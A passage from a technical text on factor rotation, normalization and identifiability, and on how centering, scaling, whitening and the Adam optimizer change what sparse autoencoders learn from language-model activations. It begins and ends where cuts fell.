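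$$\rho^2 - (1 - \rho^2) = 2\rho^2 - 1.$$

Louis Guttman drew attention to this minimum in 1955. For three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, $\rho^2$ is 0.77, so two equally valid sets of scores on the same factor can have a correlation as low as 0.53. If the data predict less than half of the factor's variance, the correlation can be negative.

Steiger stresses that a larger sample does not help, because the formula already assumes the population covariance. He also rejects the defence that further tests of the same ability would determine the factor, because that argument assumes unobserved variables will follow the same factors. Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, notes that few textbooks mention the problem, which leaves many researchers unaware of it.

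Principal components avoid this problem because each is a function of the observed variables. In 1976 Steiger and Peter Schönemann described a wider class of such methods, which they named regression component models. An SAE's encoder likewise computes each coefficient from the activation, so a trained SAE gives one set of coefficients per token. The open question for SAEs is whether the directions are unique.

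### Simple structure and varimax

L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1935 to choose the rotation that gives the loadings as many zeros as possible. He called the result simple structure. His rules, as Browne lists them, require each variable to have a zero loading on at least one factor, and each of the $q$ factors to have at least $q$ zero loadings. For every pair of factors, several variables should load on one but not the other, and few should load on both. If there are four or more factors, several variables should also load on neither factor in each pair.

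Thurstone checked these rules by eye. If the loadings on two factors satisfy them, a scatter plot of the loadings shows two streaks of points along the axes, many points near the origin and few elsewhere. He warned that if the points form a round cloud, the analyst will be unconvinced wherever the axes are drawn. Rotating the axes by hand could take weeks or months, but it let analysts use what they already knew about the variables.

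Henry Kaiser's varimax criterion of 1958 turned the search into a calculation. With $B = LT$ as the rotated loadings of $d$ variables on $q$ factors, it maximizes

$$V(T) = \sum_{j=1}^{q}\left[\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} b_{ij}^4 - \Big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} b_{ij}^2\Big)^2\right]$$

over orthogonal matrices $T$. The expression in brackets is the variance of the squared loadings in one column. It is large when a few loadings are large and the others are close to zero.

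Suppose that four school tests have the loadings on the left of this table.

| Test | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.566 | 0.566 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Reading | 0.424 | 0.424 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Algebra | 0.566 | −0.566 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Geometry | 0.424 | −0.424 | 0 | 0.6 |

Turning the axes by 45° and reversing the sign of one factor gives the loadings on the right. Both sets of loadings imply a correlation of 0.48 between vocabulary and reading and zero between vocabulary and algebra, but the criterion rises from 0.0098 to 0.1446. At an angle $\theta$ from the rotated axes, the criterion equals $0.1446 - 0.1348\sin^2 2\theta$, so the rotated loadings maximize it and the original loadings, at $\theta = 45°$, minimize it.

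An analyst would call the original factors general ability and a contrast between verbal and mathematical skill, and the rotated ones verbal and mathematical ability. The data support both descriptions equally. Jolliffe points out that a component with nearly equal loadings on every variable is also simple, because it is an average. In his example of ten intelligence tests taken by 150 children on the Isle of Wight, the first unrotated component is such an average. Most rotation criteria avoid this kind of simplicity.

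### Kaiser's rescaling of the rows

Kaiser also recommended rescaling the loadings before rotation. The analyst divides each variable's row of loadings by $h_i$, so that every row has length one, then rotates and multiplies the rows by $h_i$ again. Here $h_i^2 = \sum_j b_{ij}^2$ is the variable's communality, the part of its variance that the factors explain, which rotation does not change. The final loadings fit the data as well as any other rotation of them, but the axes can differ from those varimax finds without rescaling.

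The difference arises because varimax uses fourth powers. With two factors, a row of length $h$ at an angle $\varphi$ from the first axis contributes $h^4(3 + \cos 4\varphi)/4$ to the sum of fourth powers, so a test whose row has length 0.8 counts 16 times as much as one whose row has length 0.4. In one example, two tests have rows of length 0.8 at right angles to each other, and four have rows of length 0.4. Each long row has two short rows 20° away from it, all rotated in the same direction. Without Kaiser's step, varimax places the axes 1.7° from the two long rows. With it, the four weaker tests have twice the combined influence of the two strong ones, and the axes move to 13.9° from the long rows.

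Kaiser wanted each variable to have the same influence, partly so that results would generalize better to other sets of tests. Browne warns that equalizing influence can do harm in small samples, because it gives more weight to variables with small communalities, whose loadings are also unstable. Autoscaling in metabolomics has the same weakness.

Browne also discusses data for which varimax fails although a simple structure exists. Thurstone invented thirty boxes and computed 26 nonlinear functions of their height, length and weight. He recovered a simple structure with three factors by hand. Varimax misses it because the criterion favours solutions in which every variable depends on a single factor, and only three of the 26 do. Edward Cureton and Stanley Mulaik later devised a different weighting of the rows that gives less influence to variables likely to depend on several factors. The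 choice of weights before rotation therefore determines whether the method finds the structure Thurstone built into these data.

Rotation algorithms can also stop at a local optimum. Browne therefore recommends repeating the rotation from many random starting points, and used 20 for each criterion on a standard set of 24 psychological tests. Most criteria gave the same solution from every start, but geomin gave two when he restricted it to uncorrelated factors. Training SAEs from several random seeds is a similar check. Neither check would reveal a criterion that leads to the wrong axes from every start.

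### Jolliffe's result on normalization

Principal components have definite axes, but analysts often rotate them too, to make them easier to interpret. Unrotated components have two convenient properties: their weight vectors are perpendicular, and their scores (the values of the components for each observation) are uncorrelated. Jolliffe showed in 1995 that rotation generally destroys at least one of these properties, and which one depends on how the analyst scales the weight vectors beforehand.

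Let the columns of $V$ be the first $q$ principal directions, each of length one, and let $\Lambda$ be the diagonal matrix of their variances. The analyst multiplies the columns by the entries of a diagonal matrix $K$ and then rotates, which gives the weights $B = VKT$. Applying these to the centered data gives the new scores. The inner products of the weight vectors and the covariances of the scores are

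$$B^\top B = T^\top K^2 T, \qquad B^\top \Sigma B = T^\top K\Lambda K\,T.$$

Off-diagonal entries of zero mean perpendicular weights in the first matrix and uncorrelated scores in the second. Jolliffe compared three choices of $K$.

| Length of each weight vector before rotation | $B^\top B$ | Covariance of scores | Property that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $I$ | $T^\top\Lambda T$ | perpendicular weights |
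| $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ | $T^\top\Lambda T$ | $T^\top\Lambda^2 T$ | neither |
| $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ | $T^\top\Lambda^{-1}T$ | $I$ | uncorrelated scores |

A rotation that mixes two components keeps their weight vectors perpendicular and their scores uncorrelated only if the two have equal entries in $K^2$ and in $K^2\Lambda$, which requires equal variances. With variances of 4 and 1 and a rotation of 45°, weight vectors of length one remain perpendicular, but the absolute correlation between the scores becomes 0.6. If the analyst first divides the vectors by the components' standard deviations, the scores remain uncorrelated, but the vectors meet at 53°. If the analyst multiplies by the standard deviations instead, the vectors meet at 53° and the scores have a correlation of 0.88.

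Jolliffe compared all three scalings on autumn sea surface temperatures for 16 areas of the Mediterranean over 43 years, rotating three components by varimax. Each scaling produced a component with large weights in the eastern Mediterranean. With vectors of length one, this component's vector was orthogonal to the other two, but its scores had correlations of 0.21 and 0.35 with theirs. With vectors of length $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, the scores were uncorrelated, but the component's vector was at angles of 61° and 48° to the other two. The component also gained a negative region in the central Mediterranean and a large positive weight at the western end. Vectors of length $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, a common default in software, were not orthogonal after rotation, and their scores were correlated.

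Many climate scientists nevertheless used that default and stated that their rotated components were uncorrelated. Mestas-Nuñez (2000), in *Orthogonality Properties of Rotated Empirical Modes*, explains that both sides could be right because they defined scores differently. Jolliffe applied the rotated weights to the data, which is called the analysis form. The climate scientists wrote the data as a product of scores and patterns, which is called the synthesis form. In the synthesis form, multiplying a pattern by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ requires dividing its scores by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, so the scores have equal variances and remain uncorrelated after rotation. Mestas-Nuñez prefers this form because multiplying the scores by the patterns gives back the data.

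An SAE's encoder corresponds to the analysis form and its decoder to the synthesis form, so a change of scale must affect them in opposite ways to keep the reconstruction the same.

The choice of normalization can alter a scientific conclusion. Mestas-Nuñez analysed global sea surface temperatures from 1856 to 1991 after removing the El Niño cycle and rotated ten components. Two normalizations of the synthesis form gave very similar maps, and the two time series for the leading North Atlantic pattern had a correlation of 0.96. But one normalization forces all correlations between rotated patterns to be zero, so the zero correlation between the North Pacific and the central tropical Pacific is not evidence that the regions are unconnected. The other normalization allows correlations, and gives −0.4 for the same pair.

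This is a close precedent for preprocessing activations, because a routine rescaling before the search for interpretable axes changes the axes and the relations among them. Jolliffe's remedy is to rotate only components with similar variances. In ratings of painters on four artistic qualities, the component variances were 2.27, 1.04, 0.40 and 0.29. He rotated only the last two, and changing the normalization moved the rotated vectors by just 6° and 2°. This remedy can't be applied to PC1 in a language model with massive activations, because no other component has a variance close to PC1's.

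### When varimax finds the right factors

Jolliffe's result says what each normalization preserves, but not which one leads to the true factors, if there are any. Rohe and Zeng answer that question under a statistical model. They assume that the factors are independent of one another and leptokurtic, which means that they have heavier tails than a normal distribution. The measure of tail weight is the kurtosis

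$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}(f - \mathbb{E}f)^4}{\big(\mathbb{E}(f - \mathbb{E}f)^2\big)^2},$$

which is 3 for a normal variable and more than 3 for a leptokurtic one.

Their argument starts from a theorem that James Clerk Maxwell published in 1860. Among distributions of independent variables, only the normal distribution looks the same after every rotation. The impossibility result of 1956 therefore depends on normal factors, and other distributions can leave evidence of the right axes. For independent factors with mean zero, variance one and kurtosis $\kappa_j$, a combination with weights $a$ of total squared length one has the fourth moment

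$$\mathbb{E}(a^\top f)^4 = 3 + \sum_j (\kappa_j - 3)\,a_j^4.$$

If every $\kappa_j$ is 3, all combinations have the same fourth moment. But an equal mixture of two factors with a kurtosis of 9 has a fourth moment of 6, compared with 9 for each factor alone. When applied to scores with variance one, varimax maximizes the sum of these fourth moments. Rohe and Zeng prove that, in the population, its solution is the true factors, up to order and sign.

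Independence also determines the normalization in this case, because independent factors with variance one differ from the standardized principal component scores only by an orthogonal matrix. Those scores are therefore the right ones to rotate. If the analyst skips centering, independent factors with nonzero means have columns of values that are not perpendicular, so no orthogonal rotation can recover them.

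A short theorem shows that any variable with a finite fourth moment is leptokurtic (has kurtosis above 3) if it equals zero with probability above 5/6 but below one. When Thurstone looked for zeros, he was therefore in effect checking a condition under which varimax works. A dictionary with 64 active features out of 3,072 easily meets this condition, since its features are active on one token in 48 on average. A feature that is simply on or off and is active at that rate has a kurtosis of 46.

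Rohe and Zeng illustrate the method with a table that records which of 102,660 words occur in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. The row and column sums varied by several orders of magnitude, so they first rescaled the table, and they also centered it. They discarded twelve of the 50 leading components because a few outlying articles dominated them, then rotated the eight largest of the rest. The scatter plots had the streaks that Thurstone looked for, and varimax aligned them with the axes. The example shows that the streaks occur in real data, although the true factors behind the articles are unknown.

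Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, prove that for a fixed kurtosis above 3, the number of observations must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of factors. That rate is also sufficient up to a logarithmic factor. Their guarantee requires more data as the kurtosis approaches 3.

Their proof shows how small samples can favor the wrong axes. With $q$ factors, each observation is a vector of length about $\sqrt{q}$. An orthogonal matrix can turn $q/2$ of the axes toward individual observations, and each of these axes adds about $q^2$ to the sum of fourth powers, for a total on the order of $q^3$. The true axes give a sum on the order of $Nq$ for $N$ observations, so the false axes give a larger sum when $N$ is well below $q^2$.

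For 768 factors, one for each coordinate of GPT-2's activations, $q^2$ is about 590,000, a small number of tokens by current standards. It would be 17 billion for a dictionary of 131,072 directions, but the proof does not cover dictionaries that large because it concerns orthogonal rotations, and the directions in such a dictionary cannot all be perpendicular.

### Sparse codes with more directions than dimensions

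When a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, some weighted combinations of its directions add up to zero, so even a fixed dictionary can represent the same activation with infinitely many sets of coefficients. Sparsity then has to determine both the directions and the coefficients.

Sparsity can make the original directions identifiable under suitable conditions. For example, if three directions in three-dimensional space do not lie in one plane, and every activation combines exactly two of them, the activations lie on three planes. With enough activations, an analyst can identify the planes, and each pair of planes meets in a line along one of the original directions. Almost any other choice of three directions would need all three coefficients for most activations.

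Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer generalized this in 2015, in *When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data from Subsamples?* They assume that each data point combines at most $k$ of $m$ directions and that two different such combinations never give the same point. If the data cover the possible combinations well enough, any dictionary of $m$ directions that reproduces the data with at most $k$ active at a time matches the original, apart from the order, scale and sign of its directions. Requiring directions of length one and nonnegative coefficients fixes the scale and sign, leaving only the order undetermined.

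These conditions are much stricter than those of SAE training. Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires a number of samples that grows with the number of possible sets of active features, and there are more than $10^{133}$ ways to choose 64 features from 3,072. The theorem also assumes exact reconstruction and the correct $k$ and $m$, but SAEs leave some reconstruction error, and researchers choose $k$ and $m$ without knowing the true values. The theorem applies to any dictionary that meets the conditions, but it does not guarantee that gradient descent will find one.

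### How far trained dictionaries agree

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama-3-8B from different random seeds, shared only about 30% of their features. They found the same kind of disagreement in three language models and with several types of SAE. Delisle and Tan's sharing rates are higher, but the dictionaries differ in size, model and position in the network, so the comparison does not show which training method is more stable.

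Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity. This may be because limiting the number of active features doesn't fully determine their directions. Suppose two perpendicular features are always active together, in varying positive amounts. A pair of directions 120° apart in the same plane, placed symmetrically around the original pair, reproduces the same activations, also with two positive coefficients. Both pairs therefore satisfy the TopK limit equally well. The L1 penalty is lower for the original pair, because the sum of the coefficients is 41% larger for the wider pair on every activation. Rescaling the coordinates can change which pair has the lower penalty, because the penalty depends on how the directions' lengths are measured.

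In that example the plane is well determined even though the directions within it are not. Dictionaries trained from two seeds could learn the same plane and still share neither feature under a test that compares single directions. A low sharing rate may therefore understate how much two dictionaries have in common. In 2026 Gerasimov and colleagues considered reproducible subspaces of this kind as an alternative to matching single features.

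SAEs with different dictionary sizes also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find a complete list of indivisible features. When they inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed information. Others could replace similar features that the smaller SAE already had. They also trained a second SAE on the decoder columns of the first and found that many columns were combinations. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people.

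Optimizing for sparsity favors such combinations. If three perpendicular features of strength one often occur together, a dictionary with spare directions can give the combination its own direction. One coefficient of 1.73 then replaces three that add up to 3, which lowers both the L1 penalty and the number of active features. Hillar and Sommer's theorem does not rule this out, because it compares only dictionaries of the same size. Jolliffe described a similar difficulty with rotated components, which can appear, disappear and reappear as the analyst changes how many components to rotate.

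## What a linear transformation changes in the dictionary problem

Centering, scaling by fixed factors and whitening all have the form

$$y = A(x - m),$$

where $m$ is a fixed vector and $A$ is an invertible matrix. For a global factor, $A$ is $c$ times the identity. For division by standard deviations it is diagonal with entries $1/s_j$, and for whitening it is $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. Division by each token's norm does not fit this form. Any SAE trained on $y$ can be rewritten as an SAE on $x$, so algebra alone shows how the two training problems differ.

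### The change of metric

Suppose an SAE reconstructs $y$ as $\hat y$. In the original coordinates the reconstruction is $\hat x = m + A^{-1}\hat y$, so $y - \hat y = A(x - \hat x)$ and

$$\lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2 = (x - \hat x)^\top A^\top A\,(x - \hat x).$$

Training on transformed activations with ordinary squared error is therefore the same as training on the original ones with the error metric $A^\top A$. An error of length one in the direction $u$ adds $\lVert Au\rVert^2$ to the loss. If two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 1, dividing each by its standard deviation means that a one-unit error in the original activations adds 0.01 to the loss in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The vector $m$ cancels because it shifts an activation and its reconstruction equally.

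Two matrices give the same metric whenever one is a rotation of the other. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2026) whitens with $D^{-1/2}E^\top$, where the columns of $E$ are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ and $D$ holds the eigenvalues. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1/2} = ED^{-1/2}E^\top$ does the same and then rotates the result back toward the original axes. Both give the metric $A^\top A = \Sigma^{-1}$.

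The metric matters only because dictionaries reconstruct activations imperfectly. If a dictionary reconstructed every activation exactly with $k$ features, its error would be zero under every $A$, and Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem would apply equally in either set of coordinates. But Delisle and Tan's standard TopK SAEs leave between 12% and 33% of the content variance unexplained, and changing the metric can change which part is left unexplained.

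### Mapping features back

Let the SAE trained on $y$ have decoder columns $d_i$ and encoder rows $w_i$. In the original coordinates its reconstruction is

$$\hat x = m + A^{-1}b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\,A^{-1}d_i,$$

and the inner products in its encoder become $w_i^\top A(x - m) = (A^\top w_i)^\top(x - m)$. Decoder directions therefore map back by $A^{-1}$ and encoder directions by $A^\top$.

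Mapping from standardized back to original coordinates can distort decoder and encoder directions in opposite ways. If the two original coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 1, the perpendicular decoder columns $(0.707, 0.707)$ and $(0.707, -0.707)$ map back to $(7.07, 0.707)$ and $(7.07, -0.707)$, which are only 11° apart. Encoder rows with the same standardized values map back to $(0.0707, 0.707)$ and $(0.0707, -0.707)$, which are 169° apart. A cosine between features therefore means little unless we know which coordinates it was computed in.

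An invertible linear transformation of the activations preserves the inner product of an encoder row $w$ with a decoder column $d$, because $(A^\top w)^\top(A^{-1}d) = w^\top d$. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) use this product to measure feature quality. In the SAEs they examined, many features had a product near one and many others had a product near zero. The product correlated at 0.65 with how closely a feature matched one in a second dictionary. They preferred it to a cosine because it does not change when the encoder is multiplied by a number and the decoder is divided by the same number.

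If the true directions are known, they have to be transformed along with the activations. Sarawatula and Klindt do this in a two-dimensional simulation, multiplying the true dictionary by the whitening matrix before measuring how well a candidate dictionary recovers it. But their recovery scores before and after whitening are cosines in different coordinates, so directions with equal scores may not be equally accurate in the original space.

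Mapping back also changes the lengths of the columns. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording how the decoder is normalized, because normalization changes the scale of the coefficients. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov and colleagues fold the mean and standard deviation of the activations into the SAE's weights after training, then restore the columns to length one and rescale the encoder to compensate.

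This last step leaves the output of a ReLU SAE unchanged. It also leaves the output of a TopK SAE unchanged if every coefficient changes by the same factor, as happens with a single standard deviation for the whole layer. With one standard deviation per coordinate, the coefficients change by different factors and their ranking can change, so the TopK SAE may select different features. Selecting features by their old coefficients and then rescaling those coefficients avoids this problem.

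### Price, competition and training

A linear transformation changes the error metric, and it can also change the sparsity penalty on a coefficient, which latents a TopK SAE keeps active, and how training proceeds.

Suppose an activation contains an amount $a$ of a direction $d$ that has unit length in the original coordinates. After the transformation $A$, this contribution has length $a\lVert Ad\rVert$. If the decoder columns have unit length in the transformed space, the coefficient equals that length, and the L1 penalty on it is $\lambda a\lVert Ad\rVert$. The penalty is the same under another convention described by Brzozowski and Chung, which leaves the column lengths free and multiplies each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its column.

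If nothing else is present, the SAE minimizes $(a\lVert Ad\rVert - z)^2 + \lambda z$. The best coefficient is $z = a\lVert Ad\rVert - \lambda/2$, so the amount recovered in the original units is

$$a - \frac{\lambda}{2\lVert Ad\rVert},$$

or zero if this is negative. The shrinkage that Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe therefore depends on the direction. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and no transformation, the SAE underestimates every amount by 0.25. After division by standard deviations of 10 and 1, it underestimates amounts along the first coordinate by 2.5 and along the second by 0.25. Whitening makes the shrinkage along each principal direction proportional to the standard deviation there.

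The penalty on each feature's coefficient also affects whether a dictionary merges features that often occur together. In the earlier example of three perpendicular features of equal strength, merging them lowers the sum of the coefficients by 42%. If $A$ makes the first feature's contribution ten times as long as each of the others, merging lowers the sum by only 16%, from 12 to 10.1.

**Competition in a TopK SAE.** TopK does not penalize the size of a coefficient, but it uses size to choose which features to keep. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the encoder as a projection, in which TopK replaces the vector of encoder outputs with the nearest vector that has no negative entries and at most $k$ nonzero ones. Suppose the decoder columns have length one, $k = 1$, and a token has a contribution of 5 along the first coordinate and 2 along the second.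 A dictionary for the raw activations keeps the first. Dividing the coordinates by 10 and 1 changes the contributions to 0.5 and 2, so a dictionary for the scaled activations keeps the second.

Hindupur and colleagues also describe the region of activation space in which a feature can be active, which is a half-space for ReLU and a union of pyramids for TopK. An invertible linear map turns half-spaces into half-spaces and pyramids into pyramids, so the encoder can still represent every region it could before. The map does change which regions are compatible with coefficients of the right size, because TopK uses the same coefficient to rank the feature and to reconstruct the activation.

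The competition among features affects which ones a dictionary learns as well as which ones it selects. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) points out that features that are rarely selected receive little training signal and may never develop. In SAEs for Qwen3-8B, Naihin and Stambler replaced the encoder's inner product with a score that depends much less on the activation's length. Reconstruction was equally good, but the accuracy of the best single feature on eight classification tasks rose from 66.7% to 80.8%. Reweighting the loss so that tokens of different lengths had equal gradients barely helped, which suggests that competition has its own effect, separate from the error metric's. This is only indirect evidence about linear transformations, because the experiment concerned differences in scale between tokens, not between directions.

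**Initialization and optimization.** Delisle and Tan draw the initial decoder columns evenly from all directions and copy them into the encoder. Directions spread evenly in the transformed space are spread unevenly in the original one. For whitening, the initial decoder columns map back to vectors whose covariance is proportional to $\Sigma$, so they concentrate near the directions of large variance, while the encoder rows concentrate near those of small variance.

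Without whitening, the columns start out spread evenly across directions, but those directions contribute unequally to the variance of the encoder's inner products. In GPT-2, PC1 holds 97% of the activation variance, so on average it also accounts for 97% of the initial variance of the inner products. The first rounds of TopK selection therefore depend mostly on how the columns happen to align with PC1.

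Initialization can change the features even when the objective stays the same. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan initialized one decoder column along PC1 and then trained as usual. The sharing rate among the 50 most important features rose from 5.5% to 68%. Reconstruction got slightly worse, with median content FVU rising from 0.149 to 0.165.

Linear transformations also affect how fast training learns different directions. When plain gradient descent fits a linear map, the error along each principal direction of the inputs shrinks at a rate proportional to the variance in that direction. With variances of 100 and 1, the first direction is learned about a hundred times faster, and whitening makes the rates equal. One reason Simon and colleagues use whitening is to revive dead features during training in layers whose activations occupy few dimensions.

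### Rotations and the Adam optimizer

If $A$ is orthogonal, $A^\top A$ is the identity, so the transformation preserves all lengths and angles. It also preserves the reconstruction error, the penalty on each coefficient and the TopK ranking. Applying $A$ to the best dictionary for the original activations therefore gives the best dictionary for the transformed ones. Random initial columns also keep the same distribution.

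One published penalty is an exception. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) weights each coefficient by the L1 norm of its decoder column, which is the sum of the absolute values of the column's entries. With 768 coordinates, this norm is 1 for a unit-length column along an axis and 27.7 for a unit-length column spread evenly over all the coordinates. The penalty therefore penalizes directions along the axes less, so a rotation changes the objective.

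The optimizer can also break the symmetry. Many SAEs are trained with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) explains that squaring a vector entry by entry and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first.

Rotating the coordinates can change the direction of Adam's steps. For a gradient of $(1, 0.01)$, Adam's first step has nearly the same size in every coordinate, so it is proportional to $(1, 1)$. If the problem is rotated by 45°, the gradient becomes $(0.700, 0.714)$ and the step is again proportional to $(1, 1)$. Rotating that step back gives a vector along the first axis, 45° away from the original step. With plain gradient descent, the two steps would be the same after rotating back. Reordering the coordinates or reversing their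 signs does not cause this discrepancy in Adam.

In transformers these differences can be large. Singh trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function but whose attention weights differed by a rotation. Under Adam the copies diverged at the first step. By the end of training there was a 56% difference between the products of their query and key weights, which determine where attention goes. Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that GPT-2 trained 16% more slowly when they rotated all its weights together. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) also reports that a rotated GPT-2 trained significantly worse.

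Rotating an SAE's activations is a milder change than these global rotations. It acts separately on each encoder row (the weights leading into one feature) and each decoder column (the weights leading out of one feature). Maes and colleagues found no significant harm from rotations within the weights leading into a single neuron, but rotations within the weights leading out of one slowed training somewhat. These results come from training transformers and image models, so they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect on an SAE.

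### One factor for the whole layer

For a global factor $c$, let $a_i$ be the amount of feature $i$ in the original units. The coefficients become $c\,a_i$, and the loss is

$$c^2\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda c\sum_i a_i = c^2\Big(\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\sum_i a_i\Big).$$

The factor $c^2$ does not affect which dictionary is best, so scaling the activations by $c$ has the same effect as replacing the penalty $\lambda$ with $\lambda/c$. If one layer's activations are another's multiplied by 20, the same $\lambda$ penalizes them a twentieth as much, and the SAE uses more features. Correcting this requires either multiplying $\lambda$ by 20 or dividing the activations by 20. *Gemma Scope* rescales each layer's activations for this reason.

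Multiplying all activations by a positive constant $c$ does not change the ideal dictionary for a TopK SAE, because it multiplies every squared error by $c^2$ and preserves the ranking of the coefficients. Training may still differ, because the biases have to become $c$ times as large, while the encoder and decoder weights can stay the same. Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at most in each step, so with Delisle and Tan's learning rate of 0.0003 and 20,000 steps, a bias that starts at zero can move by only about 6. If the bias had to reach 60, it would fall far short, but dividing the activations by 20 would lower the target to 3.

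### Different factors for different directions

Every invertible $A$ changes the error metric by more than a constant factor, unless it is a rotation, a global rescaling or a combination of the two. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation $s_j$ gives the metric $\operatorname{diag}(1/s_j^2)$, which measures errors relative to the usual variation of each coordinate. Whitening gives $\Sigma^{-1}$, which does the same for each principal direction. In GPT-2, whitening reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 1/768, or 0.13%. Reconstructing PC1 then reduces the SAE's loss no more than reconstructing any other direction equally well.

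Unlike whitening, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation depends on the choice of axes, because a rotation mixes the coordinates and so changes their standard deviations. Rotating the activations before whitening them only rotates the result.

### Undoing the transformation before computing the loss

An SAE can also take transformed activations as input but compute its loss after mapping the reconstruction back to the original space. The reconstruction error is then $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$ again, so the transformation no longer changes the metric. The transformation's remaining effect depends on the decoder columns. The following is a mathematical derivation, not an experimental finding.

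Suppose the columns of a TopK SAE can have any length. Then any SAE on the transformed activations, with encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ and decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$, corresponds to an SAE on the original activations with encoder $W_{\text{enc}}A$, decoder $A^{-1}W_{\text{dec}}$ and the biases mapped back accordingly. The two SAEs have the same coefficients, active features, reconstructions and loss. The correspondence also holds in the other direction, so the transformation only reparametrizes the SAE, and any difference in the results must come from initialization or optimization.

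If the columns must have length one in the transformed space, a feature's coefficient is $\lVert Ad\rVert$ times what it would be with columns of length one in the original space. TopK then ranks contributions by their transformed lengths, although the loss measures errors in the original units. An L1 penalty creates a similar mismatch because it penalizes contributions by their transformed lengths.

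| Loss computed on | Decoder columns in a TopK SAE | Error metric | Ranking of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformed activations | length one after transformation | $A^\top A$ | by transformed length |
| transformed activations | free length | $A^\top A$ | adjustable through column lengths |
| original activations | length one after transformation | ordinary | by transformed length |
| original activations | free length | ordinary | adjustable, as without the transformation |

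Sarawatula and Klindt compute the sparsity penalty in the whitened space but undo the whitening before computing the reconstruction loss. Whitening improved several of their interpretability measures. This improvement cannot come from weighting errors equally across the whitened directions, because the loss measures error in the original space. It must come from how the sparsity penalty weights coefficients, how coefficients compete under TopK, or how training proceeds.

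The space used to evaluate an SAE can be chosen separately from the space used to train it. Delisle and Tan undo the preprocessing before they compare reconstruction errors, so all their SAEs are on the same scale whatever the training loss was. The choice can matter a lot. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, trained on activations normalized token by token, they found that content FVU was 10.9 times the total FVU in the original space but only 1.03 times in the normalized space.

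### Room for one feature

Suppose activations have five coordinates and contain two independent concepts. Concept A has variance 9 in the first coordinate. Concept B has variance 0.25 in each of the other four, which are perfectly correlated, so the variance along B's direction, $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, is $4 \times 0.25 = 1$. The dictionary has room for one direction and, as in the four-token example, learns PC1, which here is A's direction.

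| Coordinates used for the loss | Variance of A | Variance of B | Best single direction | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 9 | 1 | A | 10% |
| divided by standard deviations | 1 | 4 | B | 20% |
| whitened within the occupied plane | 1 | 1 | tie | 50% |

The activations lie in a plane within the five-dimensional space, so whitening has to be restricted to that plane. All three versions of the data contain both concepts, and the concepts' directions map back to the same lines in the original space. The transformation only changes which concept is better to represent when the dictionary has room for just one.

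B wins after standardization because it is spread over four coordinates, each of which then counts as much as A's one. This advantage depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the last four axes so that B lies along one of them leaves the concepts unchanged, but B then has variance 1 in that coordinate and none in the other three. Dividing each of the two varying coordinates by its standard deviation now gives a tie.

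If the SAE takes standardized activations but computes its loss in the original units, the best single direction is A again. If the dictionary has room for both directions but only one can be active per token, the mismatch between ranking and loss reappears. Suppose both concepts are present at one standard deviation. Their contributions have lengths 3 and 1 in the original space but 1 and 2 after standardization. With columns of length one in the standardized space, TopK keeps B and leaves a squared error of 9, although keeping A would leave an error of only 1. The encoder could avoid this by learning to suppress B whenever A is present. More simply, if column lengths are free, making A's column a quarter as long raises its coefficient from 1 to 4, so TopK keeps A.

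After whitening, every direction in the plane has variance one and leaves the same error, so A and B tie with every mixture of the two, and only sparsity can break the tie. Suppose that each concept is either on or off and is present on a share $p$ of tokens. At variance one, its average coefficient is $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which is 0.33 for a concept present on 10% of tokens and 0.10 for one present on 1%. A small L1 penalty would therefore select the rarer concept. If the two are equally common, an equal mixture has an average coefficient 41% higher than either concept alone, so the penalty rules out the mixture but leaves A and B tied.

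## Centering: what subtracting the mean does

Centering subtracts the same vector, the mean, from every activation, so it doesn't change the error metric or the covariance matrix. But it affects any method without an offset, such as PCA on raw data, and it can affect an SAE, which has to learn its offset.

### Uncentered PCA

In some applications, researchers run PCA without subtracting the mean. Jolliffe and Cadima explain that this replaces the covariance matrix with the matrix of second moments about zero,

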